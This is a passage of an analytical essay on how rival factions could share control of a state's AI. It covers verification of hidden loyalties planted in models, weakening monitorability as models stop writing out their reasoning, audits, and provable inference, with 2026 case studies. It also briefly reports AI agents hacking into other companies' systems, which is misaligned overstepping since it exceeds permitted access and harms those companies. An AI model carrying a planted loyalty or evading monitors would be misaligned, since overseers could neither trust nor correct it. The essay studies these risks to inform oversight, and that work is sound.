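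In the earlier commitment problem, only a punishment of more than 37.5 units would deter the winner from breaking the deal. Suppose the AI system refuses 95 per cent of forbidden orders. If a refusal has no consequences for the winner, it can keep trying, and the system has a 64 per cent chance of obeying at least one of 20 forbidden orders, assuming each has the same independent chance of being obeyed. If the system instead reports every refused order to the other factions, they can deter a risk-neutral winner from trying even once with a punishment of about two units.

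This is perhaps the best reason to hope that AI could strengthen a bargain. Losers who are too weak to overthrow a ruler may still be able to embarrass him, delay his budget or withdraw from a coalition. With a reliable system, such small punishments could be enough to hold him to the deal. But the more the winner could gain by breaking the deal, the larger the punishment has to be. If successful disobedience gave the winner permanent rule worth 3,750 units more than the deal, the losers would need to threaten a loss of almost 200 units.

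### Devices for binding a future winner

In its 2026 paper on early deals, Forethought considers how the United States and China could enforce an agreement to share future resources. Some of the methods it proposes would suit factions better than countries.

One way to hold the winner to the bargain is balanced growth, in which the parties expand in proportion, so that none can break away, and answer each small violation with a small punishment. This requires that each party can see what the others have, that no single violation can be decisive, and that all care enough about the future. The American and Soviet arms treaties used satellites and inspections to meet the first condition. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped with the second by limiting defences, so that each country remained vulnerable to the other.

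If factions with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 all doubled in strength, any two could still overpower the third. But decisive technology may be easy to build in secret. At strengths of 6, 8 and 10, the strongest faction would need to hide only slightly more than 4 units of extra strength to outweigh the other two together. Balanced growth also seems to require each faction to have its own AI, which would divide state AI among them and give each a weapon to use against the others.

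The parties could also agree on terms for about 20 years and negotiate the rest later. But whoever is stronger when the deal expires could then demand better terms. The deal can also unravel early if everyone knows when it will expire and doubts that another will follow. In the last year, nobody has any future cooperation to lose, so nobody can expect the others to comply. That removes the reason to comply in the year before, and so on back to the start.

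AI could let a party bind itself. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a nuclear strike even if an attack had killed its leaders. Forethought imagines AI systems that would also retaliate when doing so no longer helped their owner, but could match the response to the offence. A party could also give an AI system the terms of a deal and the power to harm the party if it broke them. For example, the head of government's circle might let an AI system freeze the circle's access to police databases whenever the circle bypassed the council. The other factions would have to check that the system worked as the circle described, which could be as hard as checking the original promise. They would also have to accept the risk of it punishing an innocent mistake.

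The parties could build an enforcer together. Forethought's paper gives the example of an impartial, AI-controlled military force strong enough to deter either country from breaking the treaty. Factions have always had reason to seize an enforcer this powerful. The paper suggests that AI might solve this problem, because the parties would design the enforcer's motivations jointly and could in principle make them easy to verify and impossible to tamper with.

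For factions, the proposal is close to shared control, since state AI would hold much of the country's force and use it only on the council's authority. The system would therefore still need protection from capture. The proposal also suggests that factions should build the system together from the start instead of inspecting one that a single faction has built.

Forethought also suggests that rivals could merge some of their functions, as European Union members did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies, so that each would find it harder to manage alone. Factions in one state already depend on each other in this way, while two countries would need decades to become so dependent. The factions could share a single team of engineers and a single data centre for state AI, so that a faction that left would have very little.

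Forethought is unsure whether its devices would work but is more hopeful than not. It says that a deal can be worth making even if it might fail, and that the parties could combine several devices.

### What each faction would have to check

All of these arrangements depend on what the factions can verify. Four questions seem unavoidable, and answering one well doesn't answer the others.

The factions would need to know whom the system obeys when orders conflict. They could test this in simulations where the council and the head of government give it opposing instructions. Some of the hardest cases would be constitutional crises, in which each side claims to be the lawful authority, so the factions should agree on the right answers before the tests begin.

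They would also have to look for hidden loyalties. A system could pass every test of open obedience and still favour one faction in situations the tests didn't cover. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and its training code. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one compromised supplier can't corrupt every system. Each faction could send its own auditors, who would have no reason to protect one another.

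How much a clean audit result should reassure the party wing depends on how likely the audit is to find a planted loyalty. Suppose the wing thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the circle has planted one. If the audit would find half of all planted loyalties and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to 11 per cent. If it would find only a tenth, the chance falls only to 18 per cent, so the wing learns almost nothing.

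The third question is whether a rival has a second system. The council might have perfect control of the official AI while the security service ran a better one elsewhere. Checking for this is more like arms control than software testing, because inspectors would have to account for chips, data centres, electricity and contracts. Inspectors could more easily find the facilities needed to train a powerful new model than the far fewer chips needed to run a copy of an existing one.

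Lastly, they would need to know that no faction could retrain or replace the shared system after the inspection. The council could require all three factions to approve every update. But if only one faction's engineers understood the updates, that faction could still get the changes it wanted, because the other two would be approving changes they couldn't assess.

### How far the checks have come

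Developers have begun to let outsiders examine some of these matters, though mostly to check whether a model has developed harmful aims by accident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) used eight claims to argue that misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers didn't intend, were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The claim closest to the factions' worry about a planted loyalty was that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment was low, and it takes up less than a page in a chapter of more than 60 pages.

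In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capabilities would be a worrying basis for factions' trust, because the danger they care about grows as the system becomes more capable.

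The terms of that review would also trouble a suspicious rival. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it did neither. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A faction that saw only the public version might therefore have trusted the system too much.

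Better terms are possible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, drew on extensive private data. Anthropic could still redact private information, but METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Factions whose bargain took effect at a threshold like this could easily disagree about whether anyone had reached it.

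Monitoring a system in use may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tracked the properties that let an overseer catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. It found that many are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so overseers have less to read, and other methods can't yet fully replace reading it. The paper studied developers' ability to oversee their own systems, but a faction would have a harder job overseeing a system that its rival built.

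Researchers have made more progress on checking which model is running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then produce a cryptographic proof that a given response came from it. With such proofs, the factions could be sure that the model answering them had not been swapped or retrained since they inspected it.

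*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec 2026) reports that producing a proof costs 70 to 95 times as much as running the model normally, so the council could hardly prove every response. If it asked for proofs of only one response in a thousand, such as those that authorised force or surveillance, the total cost of running the system would rise by 7 to 10 per cent. A proof identifies which model ran but cannot reveal whether someone has planted a loyalty in it. If the circle had done so before the inspection, FlashProve would correctly confirm that the compromised model was still running.

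The larger problem may be that nobody has agreed on what to check. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish benchmark results, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies make few claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute.

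### What distrust does to the factions' incentives

A faction can have good reason to accept a deal without being certain it will hold. In the early bargain over 10,000 units, two factions with even odds could fight or take 5,000 each. A faction that relies on the deal will have stopped preparing for a fight, so we can assume it will end up with only 1 unit if the deal fails. With logarithmic utility, it should accept if it thinks the deal has at least a 54 per cent chance of holding, and with square-root utility, at least a 71 per cent chance.

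The faction needs a good answer to all four questions. If it is 80 per cent confident about each, and its doubts are independent, it is only 41 per cent confident that the deal will hold, and it should fight under either attitude to risk. At 90 per cent each, its confidence in the deal rises to 66 per cent, which is enough for the more cautious faction but not the other. Both would need to be about 92 per cent confident on every question to accept the deal.

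Distrust can also be self-fulfilling, even if neither faction wants sole control. A security service that distrusts the shared system has a reason to keep a second one hidden as a precaution. If the party wing suspects this, it has a reason to do the same, and each will then be right to suspect the other of hiding a system.

An offer to share can even make rivals more suspicious. Suppose the other factions think there is a 20 per cent chance that the circle has compromised the system. Suppose also that the circle would always offer to share a compromised system, since it would give up nothing, but would offer to share an uncompromised one only half the time. An offer should then raise the factions' estimate to 33 per cent. An honest circle could reduce this problem by letting its rivals inspect the system before it made the offer, or by letting them help build it.

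The same doubts weaken the case for accepting limits as insurance. In the first example of the acceptance rule, a faction that fully trusted the limits would accept them if its chance of losing power was above 29 per cent. If it is only 41 per cent confident that the limits will protect it, and expects no protection if they fail, the threshold rises to 49 per cent. At 10 per cent confidence, the threshold is 80 per cent. A faction with no confidence should refuse the limits even if it is certain to lose power eventually, because they would restrict it until then and give it no protection afterwards.

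## What disputes over control of AI have shown so far

There seems to be no public record of factions bargaining over command of a state's AI. The closest examples are a handful of American disputes, each of which resembles the opening case in only some respects. Lawsuits and recorded votes have made some of the motives in these disputes public. If factions in a one-party state have quarrelled over AI, outsiders may never see comparable evidence.

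### OpenAI's founders

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit research lab. According to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with Elon Musk, one of the founders, they realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars of computing power. By the same account, the founders agreed that summer to set up a for-profit company, and Musk then demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive.

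The timeline is one side's account, but an email from September 2017 supports it. In it, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the other founders, told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk had said he didn't want to control the finished AGI. Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces their reply that he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They expected him to keep his control as the company got closer to AGI, so they faced a commitment problem even if he meant what he said.

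Musk had apparently told the founders that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. Suppose Musk would gain 37.5 units by breaking his word, like the winner in the earlier example, and would lose 60 units if the founders left in the company's first years but only 10 if they left once it was close to AGI. Their threat to leave would then deter him in the early years, when little was at stake, but not when the company was close to AGI. The founders had no army, but they were making the main point of the force view.

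The timing also fits the early-bargaining view, since they objected while AGI was still hypothetical and nobody knew whether the company would succeed. But nothing in the quoted passages suggests that they were weighing a secure share of control against a chance at full control. They appealed to OpenAI's purpose, which they described as avoiding an "AGI dictatorship". Musk shared that fear, at least about Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival lab DeepMind. Everyone in the talks claimed to oppose a dictatorship, but they couldn't agree on who should be in charge.

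Self-interest could explain the email as well as principle could, because Brockman and Sutskever stood to lose influence under Musk. The email is harder to read as a manoeuvre on behalf of Sam Altman, who later became chief executive. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that the two also told Altman they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked him how AGI connected to his political goals.

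OpenAI rejected Musk's terms. He left its board in 2018 and founded a competing developer, xAI, in 2023, so the founders ended up at rival companies instead of sharing control of the technology. Musk later sued over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins. A jury rejected the $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict doesn't establish what any of the founders wanted in 2017.

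OpenAI did have a collective body, the non-profit's board, but the board's authority turned out to depend on the staff. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Brockman and Sutskever may have underestimated how much power employees have when hundreds of them threaten to leave together. That power would shrink if AI took over most of their work.

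The worry that a promise will become harder to keep should also apply to a state, since it requires only that one side come to depend less on the other. The option of leaving mostly doesn't carry over, because Musk could take his money elsewhere and start again, while a faction that loses control of a government can't found another state. The founders also risked shares and influence, not prison or exile, so their quarrel is not evidence about the desire for personal safety that seems to matter so much to departing rulers.

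### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic is about state AI itself, but it is between a government and a supplier, not between factions. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the court's opinion.

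In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

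Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government, finding that it had acted out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

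On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Since 2018, the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects it to take this case too. The two sides do not appear to have settled.

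Hegseth wanted AI that would carry out any lawful order, but this is only weak evidence that insecure leaders prefer obedient institutions, because nothing in the court record suggests that he acted out of fear of losing power. He wanted the same wording in AI contracts generally, which a minister who expected to stay for decades might also want. There is also an ordinary military reason for it, since commanders don't want to discover during an operation that a supplier has ruled out what they are doing.

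The majority's reasoning points to a problem that factions would face. A refusal built into state AI protects whoever is out of power, but it can look like sabotage to the people in command. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised, as reported by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. This resembles the losing factions' fear that the AI has a hidden loyalty. Judge Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, but the government still acted on the suspicion, or at least gave it as a reason. A ruler who wanted to dismantle a council's safeguards could give the same reason.

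The case also suggests that a supplier's leverage can be short-lived. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had already used Claude in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January and on the first day of the war with Iran. Even so, the department was willing to do without it in six months. A faction that supplied engineers or data could likewise lose its leverage once the state replaced them.

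Anthropic's motives are as hard to separate as Hegseth's. The company may have acted on principle, but a reputation for principle can also help a company attract customers and staff. Partisan hostility probably played some part on Hegseth's side. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes Amodei as a bogeyman for Trump's supporters and the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down.

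If Anthropic had won its argument in February, a private company would have held a veto over two uses of its models, but no rival faction would have gained a vote, so control would not have been shared. Its prohibition on mass surveillance could still have protected the opposition, whichever party that was. The courts are a collective body, but they are deciding how the government may treat a supplier that refuses. Even if they ruled for Anthropic, the executive would still have sole control of any AI it bought from another supplier. Rivals may also doubt that the courts are neutral. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, although Henderson is also a Republican appointee.

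### Congress and the defence bill

If insurance theory applies to AI, the governing party should be more willing to support legal limits on the executive's use of AI when it expects to lose the presidency.

In June 2026 the governing Republicans accepted some limits. The Senate Armed Services Committee, where they have a majority, included rules on military AI in its draft of the annual defence bill, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require that human operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control, and that the systems record how they selected targets. It would also set up a database of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

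Most of this came from Democrats. The text largely follows a bill from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and borrows heavily from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Their support is poor evidence for insurance theory, because a party that doesn't command the armed forces gives up nothing by limiting whoever does. The Republicans' agreement is more interesting. On 5 June, Trump had told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that Kelly's provision would effectively override him by writing the directive's requirement of human oversight into law. Within a week of the president's order, senators from his own party had accepted a limit that would bind him and any Democrat who succeeded him.

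The limits required little sacrifice, although they look like insurance. The Pentagon's rules already required "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology. Suppose a limit would take only 1 unit from the governing party and would prevent a tenth of a 100-unit loss. Under the acceptance rule from the discussion of insurance, the party should accept the limit if its chance of losing power is above 9 per cent. Almost any party in a democracy faces that much risk, so accepting such a limit reveals very little about whether the party expects to lose.

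The draft was also weakest where insurance would be most valuable. A party that feared a hostile successor would worry more about surveillance at home than about how drones choose targets abroad, but the committee's protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. Republicans may not be to blame, since the Reed–Coons bill had the same weakness, though its sponsors might have been anticipating what the majority would accept. Either way, there is no sign that Republican senators pressed for the protection they would need most after a defeat.

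The committee voted 18–9 to send the bill to the full Senate, but the bill also covered a $1.15 trillion defence budget, so the vote doesn't show how many members supported the AI rules. Kelly himself voted no, citing the cost and the administration's lack of transparency about the war with Iran.

Republicans who defy the administration may have reasons unconnected with AI. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. When the House Armed Services Committee considered its version of the bill, it adopted two amendments that the administration opposed, and some Republicans must have voted with Democrats for them to pass. According to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), one amendment, adopted by 30 votes to 26, would protect federal workers' collective bargaining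 rights, and the other, adopted by 29 to 27, would rename army bases that honour Confederates. Neither would do much to protect Republicans out of office. If members cross party lines on matters like these, a similar vote on AI does not by itself show that they fear defeat.

The June record therefore doesn't show the rise in support that insurance theory predicts. But it is too thin to count against the theory, because it covers only one moment and doesn't show whether Republicans' views changed around the midterm elections of 3 November. Those elections are also an awkward test. Republicans could lose control of Congress but not the presidency, which Trump holds until January 2029. A Republican who wanted protection from a Democratic president still had more than two years to arrange it, although losing Congress would make it harder for Republicans to set the terms.

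A better test would follow the same members' votes on similar limits as the 2028 presidential election approaches. If ordinary partisanship explains their votes, Republicans should start to favour strict limits only after a Democrat takes office, and Democrats should lose interest at about the same time. If insurance explains their votes, the shift among Republicans should come before a Democrat takes office, and mainly from those who expect to lose.

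### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its most advanced models can do and keep them from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

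The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments remain voluntary, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". Because the dates are public, anyone can see if a company misses one, but the accord sets no penalty.

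None of this divides command of state AI among rival factions. The duties fall on companies, which hire their own auditors, and the reports go to the companies' own boards. The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A model that faithfully followed a president's order to track opposition politicians could therefore pass all four layers. The task force that agreed the dates with the companies is part of the administration, and its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence.

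Part of the arrangement could still help factions that wanted to share control. An auditor who can detect a model breaking into systems against its developer's wishes has some of the skills needed to look for a planted loyalty. But the auditor would need access to the versions of the model that the government uses.

Public pressure and commercial interest explain the accord more easily than any of the four views. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and the midterms were five weeks away. The companies made light promises and avoided new regulation. They may have been insuring themselves in a loose sense, by accepting mild limits to head off harsher ones, but this would protect them from regulators,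 not from rivals who might take over the government. Some also had political ties to protect. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei called it "a start", and the text mentions possible future laws. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety themselves.

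Trump also said that day that he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, without suggesting who might sit on it. Such a board would be more like a collective body than anything in the accord. But if the president could choose and dismiss all ten members, it would protect his rivals no more than a court he had packed. To protect them, it would also need authority over the government's own AI, and Trump spoke only of making the tools safe.
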